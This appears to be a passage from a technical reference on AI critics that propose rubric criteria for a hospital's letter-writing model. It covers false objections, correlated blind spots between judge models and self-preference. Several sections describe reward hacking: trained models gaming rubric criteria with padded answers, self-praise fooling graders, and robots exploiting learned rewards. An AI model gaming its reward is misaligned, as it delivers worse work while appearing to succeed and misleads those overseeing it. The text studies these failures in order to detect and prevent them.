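Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on their own, as well as several larger systems, on 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Each system reviewed a clean copy of every paper and copies with planted errors. Leaving aside two small open models that did badly throughout, under 9 per cent of each system's objections to the clean astrophysics papers were clearly false. On machine learning papers, the rate was under 10 per cent for six of nine systems and between 11.5 and 22.7 per cent for the other three, which were single models with a long, detailed prompt.

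Objections about mathematics were false 30 per cent of the time in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning, compared with 3 per cent for general objections.

These rates cover only hallucinated flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues counted an objection as false only if it was clearly wrong, so true but trivial objections didn't count against a system. Other models did most of the judging, with help from code and computer algebra. Stronger models released since then may have lower rates.

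Recall has improved too, though it is hard to say by how much. Jayaram and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT in a single attempt. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model to review each part of a paper at length, found 89.7 per cent. Part of the gain over o3's 21.1 per cent comes from a narrower set of errors and a more lenient grader. The test didn't measure precision.

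### Critics given correct work

Researchers can avoid the problem of unlisted errors by giving a critic work that experts have found correct and measuring how often the critic rejects it. Unlike precision, this rate depends on how many correct pieces of work the critic rejects, not on how many objections it makes.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 machine-written proofs that mathematicians had already marked as valid or invalid. The table's last column counts a rejection only if the model's reasons also agreed with the mathematicians' analysis. All figures are percentages.

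| Model | Valid proofs wrongly rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected valid proofs but accepted most invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more invalid proofs but wrongly rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, its reasons didn't match the experts'. Kong and colleagues note that models that write better proofs are generally better at rejecting invalid ones but may penalise minor issues. Greater ability alone therefore may not make a critic less pedantic.

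### Prompts that presuppose a flaw

Asking a critic to explain and fix problems can make it report ones that don't exist. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether short programs met their stated requirements. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks.

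| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |

The effect was much smaller for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest of the three, which suggests that better models may be less sensitive to the prompt. The effect was still present, though, and the hospital's prompt is more leading than any of these. The critic is asked what is wrong with a letter, so it can't simply answer that the letter is fine.

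Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons behind 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48.2 per cent, the stated reason was faulty program logic, often without an example of an input that would make the program fail. In another 14.1 per cent, the model added a requirement that nobody had stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare, but the models were judging whether code met its requirements, and only a serious fault would justify rejecting it. A critic that only has to list problems can include many trivial ones.

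A detailed prompt can reduce a critic's false objections even when it lowers the critic's precision. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 detailed instructions for reviewing machine learning papers, its false objections fell from 12 to 9. But its total objections fell from 131 to 69, mostly because it made fewer general objections, which are rarely wrong, so its precision fell.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reduced false rejections by having the model list the code's requirements before checking the code against them. The hospital could copy this, but a list drawn from the doctor's instructions would have the same drawback as RightDiff's filter and might leave out tact.

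### Training data and raters

A critic trained mostly on flawed work may become biased towards rejection. Kong and colleagues faced this problem when they trained their own proof checker, because they had sent mathematicians the proofs that were hardest to judge, and many of those contained errors. To prevent the bias, they repaired faulty proofs and added about 1,200 of them to some 2,000 expert-marked examples. The hospital would create the same bias if it trained a critic only on rejected letters, and a more capable base model wouldn't remove it.

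Raters can also encourage bad objections by rewarding long critiques. McAleese and colleagues note that a critique covering many points will typically score higher on thoroughness and on whether it catches a planted bug. Their separate scores for nitpicks and hallucinated flaws help offset this advantage.

Raters may hardly penalise false objections unless they score accuracy separately from helpfulness. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors at two computer science conferences and surveyed them afterwards. More than 90 per cent of respondents at each conference found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8 per cent at one and 64.8 per cent at the other said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors may reasonably accept several false objections for one that saves their paper, but training a critic on such helpfulness ratings would do little to discourage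 false ones.

### Stock objections and missing context

Some objections fit almost any output, so a critic can make them without reading closely. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, found that Gemini's comments on information systems articles were consistent but offered little insight. They also cite a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues in which GPT-4 commented on a paper's implications about seven times as often as human reviewers, and on its novelty about a tenth as often. A critic can ask for more discussion of implications in almost any paper, but judging novelty takes knowledge of the field.

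GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones still seem to have this habit, as GPT-5.5's critiques of photographs it couldn't see suggest.

Better systems have made more progress on false objections caused by missing context. GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms in code reviews when Trębacz and colleagues gave it the whole project instead of only the changed lines. Jayaram and colleagues found that their tool made false claims about dates because its knowledge was outdated, and that it misread some PDF files. They addressed both problems with better search and file reading. The tool still mistakenly claimed that proofs were wrong, because those errors came from the model's own reasoning.

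The hospital can give its critic the patient's record and the doctor's instructions, which should prevent some false objections. But some relevant context may not be written down. For instance, if doctors always phone patients before sending a serious diagnosis, the letter may need less lead-up to the news than the critic assumes.

### Why recurring objections are more dangerous

The hospital wants dimensions that apply to many letters, so it will naturally look for objections that recur. Suppose it runs its critic on 100 rejected letters, groups similar objections and keeps any group that covers at least ten letters. These numbers are invented:

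| Objection | Letters | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| The letter uses formal verbs such as "commence" | 70 | Yes |
| The letter doesn't prepare the reader for a grave diagnosis | 15 | Yes |
| Sixty different hallucinated flaws | 1 each | No |

The rule removes all the isolated made-up objections, but it keeps the trivial complaint about verbs and ranks it well above the important one about bluntness. This happens because a critic can complain about verbs in nearly any letter, while bluntness is a serious fault only in letters with bad news.

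Repeating the critique of a single letter has the same weakness. An invented objection that appears in 5 per cent of independent runs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of appearing in all three of three runs, while a stock complaint that appears in 70 per cent of runs has about a one in three chance.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that critics based on GPT-5.4 rejected valid proofs and kept complaining, across random samples of their answers, about standard notation that the proofs hadn't spelled out. This is some evidence that trivial objections recur, but the test included only 11 valid proofs, so it doesn't show how common they are.

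Critics can be inconsistent in finding real errors. In SPOT, o3 found 18.4 per cent of the errors in an average run, but 37.8 per cent in at least one of four runs. Son and colleagues observe that models rarely found the same errors again. A rule that keeps only recurring objections could therefore discard correct objections along with invented ones.

Hallucinated flaws can also recur if they have a lasting cause. If the hospital's software cut off the second paragraph of every letter before the critic received it, the critic would keep reporting that the appointment date was missing. The hospital might then add a dimension for including the date, which its letters already do.

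A recurring objection may be right, since the drafting model might make the same mistake in every letter. But counting objections doesn't show whether the repetition comes from the drafting model or from the critic.

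## Does a critic share the blind spots of the model it criticises?

The hospital wants its critic to explain why people reject letters that scored highly. A flawed letter usually scores highly because the scorer missed the flaw, and the critic may miss it too. Language models make the same mistakes as each other far more often than chance would predict, and they are especially lenient with their own mistakes. Using a critic from another model family helps, but that critic still isn't independent of the scorer. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a flaw like bluntness.

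### What a high score selects for

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 letters with one flaw each. The scorer (the objective together with the model that grades letters on it) misses 30 per cent of the flaws, and so does the critic. The hospital discards the 700 letters whose flaws the scorer detects, because they get low scores. It needs the critic for the other 300, and how many of those flaws the critic catches depends on how much its misses overlap with the scorer's.

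| Flaws the critic catches | Scorer noticed (700) | Scorer missed (300) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its misses are independent of the scorer's | 490 (70%) | 210 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| If it also misses 70% of what the scorer missed | 610 (87%) | 90 (30%) | 700 (70%) |

A test on ordinary flawed letters gives 70 per cent in both cases, so it can't tell the hospital which critic it has.

A scorer can miss a flaw because the objective doesn't measure it, as with the blunt letter, or because the grading model doesn't detect it. A critic that can comment on anything might catch the first kind of flaw even if it is the same model as the grader. Shared blind spots are more worrying when the model can't detect the flaw at all, or when a similar model wrote the objective.

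The more answers a verifier checks, the more chances it has to accept a wrong one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a verifier pick one of 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. With a perfect verifier, the chosen answer was right 77.2 per cent of the time. Flipping 10 per cent of the verdicts reduced this to 53.1 per cent, and flipping 30 per cent reduced it to 28.7 per cent. If only one of the 32 answers is right, a verifier that errs 10 per cent of the time will accept about three wrong answers too. A second verifier with unrelated errors would catch most of those, but one with the same errors would accept them again.

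Training can also exploit a lenient scorer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models to write explanations and compared several imperfect rewards with an exact measure of quality. Under one simplified reward, the reported score was nearly perfect, but true quality was lower. Training against a model judge did about as well as training against the exact measure, so not every imperfect scorer fails this way.

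### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that models choose on multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 per cent.

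A judge model tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Some of the agreement between models' wrong answers may come from the questions, since some wrong options are tempting and people might choose them too. The agreement measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a critic fails where the scorer failed.

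Their third dataset is closer to the hospital's problem because it involves judgement. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because an unusual human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction.

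Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. When each model either catches a flaw or misses it, the measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the second row of the hospital's table, scorer and critic both catch 610 flaws and both miss 210, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.82. Independent errors would give $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.57.

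If scorer and critic have the same miss rate $m$, it follows that the critic's catch rate on flaws the scorer missed is

$$(1-m)(1-\kappa)$$

With $m$ at 0.3 and $\kappa$ at 0.57, this gives the 30 per cent in the table.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the test (41 per cent against 51 per cent).

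Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. This could cancel out much of the benefit of better models. Suppose newer models miss 10 per cent of flaws instead of 30, but $\kappa$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 (invented numbers). The critic then catches 90 per cent of ordinary flawed letters instead of 70, but only 54 per cent of the flaws the scorer missed, down from 56.

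Both papers tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and also found shared errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

### Models judging their own work

The drafting model is the cheapest critic to use but probably the least independent. Researchers have often found that models rate their own outputs above other models'. This alone doesn't prove bias, because a model's output may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

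*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests this by having judge models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did.

The judges in that study didn't know at first which model had written which answer, and showing them the names reduced the bias by only about 8 per cent. They seem to prefer the kind of answer they write, whether or not they know it is theirs. Hiding the author's name from the hospital's critic therefore wouldn't help much. Changing the rubric may not help either. Removing it didn't weaken the bias, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work that found judges favoured models of their own family even when they followed a rubric.

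For a critic, it matters more whether a model mistakes its own wrong answers for correct ones. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71 per cent of their wrong answers as correct.

The researchers then had each model check wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it. At those odds, a model that accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors would accept between 78 and 93 per cent of comparable errors of its own. Larger models may do better.

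Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct mistakes that they know how to correct. He inserted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, and then let the model continue. The measure of the "blind spot" is

$$1-\frac{\text{share of correct final answers when the error is in the model's answer}}{\text{share of correct final answers when the error is in the user's message}}$$

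Self-Correction Bench measures how much less often a model corrects an error in its own output than the same error in a user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error is in the user's message, and 28 per cent when it is in the model's own output, would have a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct it.

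Tsui attributes the problem to training examples that rarely show a writer making and correcting a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Models trained for reasoning had little or no blind spot.

The hospital can probably avoid most of this problem by giving the critic the letter as a text to review, instead of asking the drafting model to continue. But this won't help with flaws the model doesn't recognise in anyone's writing. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had written them, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. He treats this as a lower bound on how many of their errors they had the knowledge to catch. Jin and colleagues' models also favoured their own errors, even in a fresh context.

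### Kimi K2's self-critique

Moonshot AI used self-critique to train Kimi K2, an open model it released in 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, where a program can't check the answer, Kimi K2 wrote several responses. The same model then acted as critic, comparing the responses in pairs, and its rankings determined the reward. Moonshot had first trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data.

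The critic uses three groups of criteria:

- Core criteria cover clarity and relevance, engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- Prescriptive criteria forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, and forbid explaining why the response is good.
- Moonshot's staff wrote further criteria for particular kinds of task.

Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, and the critic weighs the rest against its own judgement. The prescriptive criteria are meant to prevent reward hacking, and the ban on explaining why a response is good targets the kind of self-praise that fooled rubric graders in other training runs. Because Moonshot wrote these rules in advance, they cover only tricks someone had already thought of.

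During training, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and expects this to improve its judgement on subjective tasks too. Checkable answers provide an outside signal, so they can expose a false belief about algebra that the writer and critic share. But if both consider a brutal opening acceptable, only the preference data or a human-written criterion could correct them.

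Moonshot concedes that the criteria may favour confident responses even where the matter is uncertain, because they penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer. If the hospital used these criteria, a letter stating that the doctors can't yet tell how well treatment will work might be ranked below one that sounds sure. The critic would be unlikely to flag false confidence, because it applies the same criteria that were used to train the drafting model to write that way.

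### How to make a critic more independent

Criticising an output can be much easier than producing one. Solving an equation may take many steps, but checking a solution only requires substituting it back in. Similarly, a model that can't write a humane letter may still detect that a letter gives the diagnosis in its first line.

Jin and colleagues argue that this advantage disappears when checking an answer requires the same judgement as producing it. When they hid a wrong answer and had the model answer the question again, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79 per cent of cases. A narrower check worked better. When the two answers differed, they turned the difference into a question about the image and had a fresh copy of the model answer it without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1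 per cent of the right ones.

The hospital could similarly ask a fresh model what the patient reads in the letter before reaching the diagnosis. The model could answer without having good taste. But as with planted flaws, the hospital would first need a hint, from another draft or a person, that the opening mattered.

Another option is a critic from a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60 per cent of all answers are right, and 75 per cent of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points.

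Checkers from other families gave the largest gains, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more similar, and was largest for mathematics and logic. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but no better at improving their own. Shared blind spots may not be the only reason self-checking helped so little. Qwen3 models had already checked their work in 96 per cent of outputs, compared with 1–2 per cent for older Llama 3 models, so there were fewer errors for a second check to find.

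Switching supplier removes only a small part of the overlap between models' errors. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points to two models' rate of agreement on wrong answers on Helm. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The hospital therefore can't assume that critics from different suppliers are independent.

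Using several critics could help, depending on how the hospital combines their objections. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 per cent). But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A reviewer can consider an objection that a letter is brutal even if only one critic raises it, though considering every objection also means reading more bad ones.

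Better letters after self-critique don't show that the critique found anything. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting a model again could account for gains that others had credited to critique. The hospital should compare the revised letters with second drafts that the model wrote without a critique.

### Reviewers' shared blind spots

Human reviewers aren't independent of one another either. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters preferred candidates with skills like their own, and note that human annotators sometimes share models' biases, such as a preference for long answers. If the hospital's reviewers are all doctors, they might all overlook that patients don't know the word "metastatic". A scorer trained on their ratings would probably overlook it too. Another doctor wouldn't be a very independent check on that scorer, so a patient or a nurse might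 be better.

Still, a reaction that patients share is good evidence of what people find acceptable, while several models may react the same way only because their developers trained them on similar text.

### Testing whether a critic is independent enough

The hospital can measure how far the critic shares the scorer's blind spots by using letters that scored highly but that reviewers then rejected. Reviewers should write down the decisive flaw in each letter before anyone reads a critique. The hospital then compares how often the critic names that flaw with how often it catches flaws of similar kinds and severity in low-scoring letters. If the critic catches 70 per cent of flaws in the low-scoring letters and 67 per cent in the rejected high scorers, it probably shares few of the scorer's blind spots. If it catches only 30 per cent in the rejected high scorers, it shares many.

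With 50 rejected letters, a measured catch rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it can be distinguished from 30 per cent but not from 60. The letters should also be to different patients. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question were so alike that they carried only as much information as 1.7 independent errors.

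The critic must also review letters that people accepted, because one that complains about bluntness in every letter would pass this test too.

General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this test. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that good overall agreement doesn't show that a judge can choose well among several answers to one prompt. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a scorer trained on a model's own successes and failures became better at picking that model's best outputs but worse on a benchmark of errors that annotators had chosen. The hospital should also repeat its test whenever it retrains the drafting model, because the new model may make different mistakes.

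A second human reviewer provides a useful standard for judging whether a critic is independent enough, since no particular catch rate makes it so. If this reviewer reads the rejected letters without the first reviewer's explanations and names the decisive flaw in 60 per cent of them, a critic that names it in 55 per cent is nearly as good at finding what the scorer missed. A critic that names it in 20 per cent isn't an adequate substitute, however well it does on ordinary letters.

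This test covers only flaws that at least one reviewer noticed. If the scorer, the critic and all the reviewers miss a flaw, the hospital needs another sign that something went wrong. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that lists failed runs in which no problem was detected under the existing criteria, and prompts a model to write new criteria for them. It can do this because it already has data on which runs failed. For the hospital, patient complaints could serve the same purpose.

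## What does a spurious dimension do to the objective?

A spurious dimension reduces the share of the score that depends on genuine dimensions, and it rewards the model for work nobody wants. If developers learn the weights from past verdicts, the spurious dimension can also get credit for quality that has another cause. The damage depends mostly on the dimension's weight and on whether outputs differ on it. Leaving out a genuine dimension can do just as much damage, so it isn't safe to reject every doubtful dimension.

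### Dilution

Suppose the hospital's rubric totals 20 points, with 4 for tact. The reward is the points a letter earns divided by the total available, as in the training Rezaei and colleagues describe, so tact accounts for 0.20 of the reward. The critic criticizes a letter for not giving reference ranges for the blood tests (the values a laboratory considers normal), and the hospital adds a 5-point criterion for them. Patients don't care about the ranges, so the criterion is spurious. The total rises to 25, so tact's share falls to 0.16, and every other genuine criterion also loses a fifth of its share.

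A spurious dimension may not affect training at all. Rezaei and colleagues' training method subtracts the average reward for a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If none of the letters gives ranges, the differences from the average and the standard deviation both shrink by a fifth, so dividing one by the other gives the same result as before.

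Dilution matters when some letters give ranges and others don't. Suppose the letters' genuine points have a standard deviation of 3, and half the letters give ranges regardless of their quality. Points from the new criterion have a standard deviation of 2.5, which raises the standard deviation of the total score to about 3.9, so a genuine difference between letters counts for 23 per cent less. If only one letter in ten gives ranges, it counts for 11 per cent less.

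Irrelevant criteria also make it harder to pick the better of two letters. Suppose the majority of five criteria decides, and each independently favours the better letter 70 per cent of the time. The majority is then right about 84 per cent of the time. Adding four criteria that are no better than coin flips lowers this to 76 per cent.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive an upper limit on a rubric's chance of picking the wrong answer. The limit falls as this ratio rises:

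$$\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\mu_k\right)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}$$

Here $\mu_k$ measures how strongly criterion $k$ favours the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and correlate. An irrelevant criterion has a $\mu_k$ of zero, so it only adds to the denominator. A criterion that tends to favour the worse answer also reduces the numerator.

More criteria help with random grading errors. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that these errors average out across a rubric if they are independent. But a spurious criterion always rewards the same thing, so its effect doesn't average out over a long training run.

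### Diversion

During training, the drafting model will learn to earn the 5 points for reference ranges by listing them in any letter that mentions a test, which is easier than preparing a patient for bad news because that takes judgement. The model will fill its letters with ranges and may cut the sentence of preparation to make room for them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a similar shift. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Its coverage score, based on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its appropriateness score, based on separate criteria that physicians wrote about whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians'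 criteria, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to test how specific changes affected the reward. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore drop that advice, name an extra item and still score higher.

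These criteria weren't spurious, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to how the reward added them up. Appropriateness reached 34.9 when the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only for complete groups, compared with 25.3 with different weights and 27.1 with much shorter answers. This is only indirect evidence about spurious dimensions, but if easy points for sensible criteria can draw a model away from the main decision, easy points for useless ones probably can too. The effect also varies by task, and in writing the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

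Grouping would help the hospital only if the groups contained no spurious criteria. Suppose one group contains tact (4 points) and a clear diagnosis (6 points), out of 20 in total, and 80 per cent of letters state the diagnosis clearly. If the criteria are independent, raising the model's chance of being tactful by one percentage point adds 0.40 points to the expected reward, on a scale of 0 to 100. If the hospital adds the 5-point criterion for ranges to this group, and 30 per cent of letters meet it, the gain falls to 0.14 points, because a tactful and clear letter without ranges would earn nothing from the group.

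Critiques easily lead to criteria of this kind, because "the letter doesn't give X" naturally becomes a reward for including X. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined rubrics in which criteria that rewarded answers for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Training greatly improved scores on those criteria, while scores on criteria about what to avoid stayed flat or fell.

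*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely too much on any one set. This wouldn't remove the hospital's problem, because the criterion for ranges would drop out no more often than the one for tact, and the average balance between them would stay about the same.

### Misattribution

The hospital could set its weights by checking which features correlated with past acceptance. Suppose reviewers accepted 90 per cent of tactful letters and 10 per cent of the others, and ignored reference ranges. But the more thorough doctors tended both to include ranges and to prepare their patients.

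| Letters | Number | Tactful | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ranges | 50 | 40 | 37 (74%) |
| Without ranges | 50 | 10 | 13 (26%) |

Leaving out one dimension can make a spurious one look important. If the hospital doesn't score tact, ranges will seem to raise acceptance by 48 percentage points and will get a large weight. A drafting model can then earn a high score by adding ranges to blunt letters, which reviewers will still accept only 10 per cent of the time. If the hospital also scores tact and has enough letters, it can see that ranges make no difference among equally tactful letters.

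Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published an early systematic study of this problem in simulated robots, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a known true reward to generate comparisons between pairs of robot movements, trained a neural network to predict the comparisons, then trained robots to maximise the network's score. The table shows the network's accuracy on new comparisons and the robots' success rate, both in per cent.

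| Task | Correct predictions | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the first task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Speed had nothing to do with success, but fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features such as speed from the network's input, the robot did much better. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant features they left in.

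Feeding was an exception because the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was relevant to the task. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned that moving further in that direction was always better, even behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant features didn't help with this.

These were small networks that learned from numerical measurements. A hospital that writes its criteria in words and sets the weights by hand avoids this kind of fitting error. But if it learns the weights from verdicts, high accuracy on more letters from the same doctors isn't reliable evidence that the weights are right, because those letters will contain the same correlation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a simpler example from a video game. Because the coin is always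 on the right, agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

### How much spurious weight is too much?

Rezaei and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers only genuine criteria. It limits the error in the direction of training to the missing weight times a factor $G$ that depends on the model. The following extension to spurious criteria is this reference's own.

Let $w_M$ be the weights of the genuine criteria still missing and $v_S$ the weights of the spurious criteria in the rubric. The difference between true value and reward is then

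$$U-R=w_M^\top f_M-v_S^\top f_S$$

where $f_M$ and $f_S$ are the grades on those criteria. The error in the gradient is the sum of an error from the first term and an error from the second. By the triangle inequality, the length of this sum is at most the two lengths added together. Applying the argument for Proposition 1 to each part gives

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\;\le\;G\left(\lVert w_M\rVert_1+\lVert v_S\rVert_1\right)$$

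A batch of new criteria therefore tightens the bound only if it recovers more genuine weight than it adds spurious weight. Suppose the hospital's rubric is missing 8 points of genuine criteria, including 4 for tact. Adding tact along with reference ranges, a spurious criterion weighted at 5 points, raises the bound from $8G$ to $9G$. If the spurious criterion is instead plain verbs, weighted at 1 point, the bound falls to $5G$. These figures assume the weight on tact is correct, because any error in it adds to the bound.

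If all new criteria have equal weight, adding them tightens the bound only when more than half are genuine and not yet in the rubric. In the audit of a GPT-5-based checker described earlier, people judged only 27 per cent of its objections to be both true and substantive. Turning every objection from such a critic into a criterion would probably loosen the bound.

The actual error may be far below the bound, so a looser bound doesn't show that training gets worse. A sharper version multiplies each criterion's weight by the standard deviation of that criterion's grades, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of letters that meet the criterion. If half the letters are tactful, leaving out tact contributes $4\times0.5=2$. If 2 per cent give ranges, the spurious criterion contributes $5\times0.14=0.7$. By this measure, adding both criteria helps, even though it raises the simple bound.

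The balance can change as training continues. Once half the letters give ranges, that criterion contributes 2.5. When all of them do, it contributes nothing because the letters no longer differ on it, even though every letter is now cluttered with ranges. A small error in the gradient therefore doesn't mean the letters are good.

The two kinds of error can also partly cancel each other out. As long as letters with ranges are usually tactful, rewarding ranges makes up for some of the missing reward for tact. This compensation stops once the drafting model learns to add ranges without tact.

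### Wrong trade-offs between genuine dimensions

Cross and colleagues showed with their restaurant agent that an objective can fail badly even if it includes everything people care about. Their theorem covers any state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the attributes are bounded, some score that rises with every attribute ranks that state highest, however little people value it.

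For example, suppose people value $2a+b$, the objective is $a+2b$, and $a$ and $b$ can't be negative or add up to more than 10. The objective is highest when all 10 units are in $b$, which people value at 10, but they would value having all 10 in $a$ at 20.

A spurious dimension can distort trade-offs in the same way. Letters that list ranges probably cover more of the test results, so rewarding ranges may act like extra weight on completeness at the expense of tact. A spurious dimension can also lead to a letter that is worse on every real attribute, which wrong trade-offs alone can't do. Maximizing the scores that Cross and colleagues study never leads to a state when another available state is better on every attribute. But rewarding ranges could produce a letter that spends half its lines on them and is less tactful, less complete and harder to read than another the model could have written.

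Ordinary errors in weights may do much less harm than the theorem allows. Gunjal and colleagues found little difference between training with and without rubric weights. But *MetaRubric* (2026), which revises its criteria during training, scored 3.17 points lower on a hard medical benchmark and 4.40 lower on a second when the researchers froze both the wording and the weights. That result doesn't separate the effect of bad weights from that of bad wording.

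### Experiments with model-written criteria

There don't seem to be any published experiments that train a language model after deliberately adding irrelevant criteria to a good rubric. The closest evidence comes from rubrics that models wrote without much checking.

Shen and colleagues tested how such rubrics affect a judge model that picks the better of two answers. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to hard questions, and PPE contains human preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows the judge's accuracy as a percentage. In each column, the same model wrote the rubric and acted as judge.

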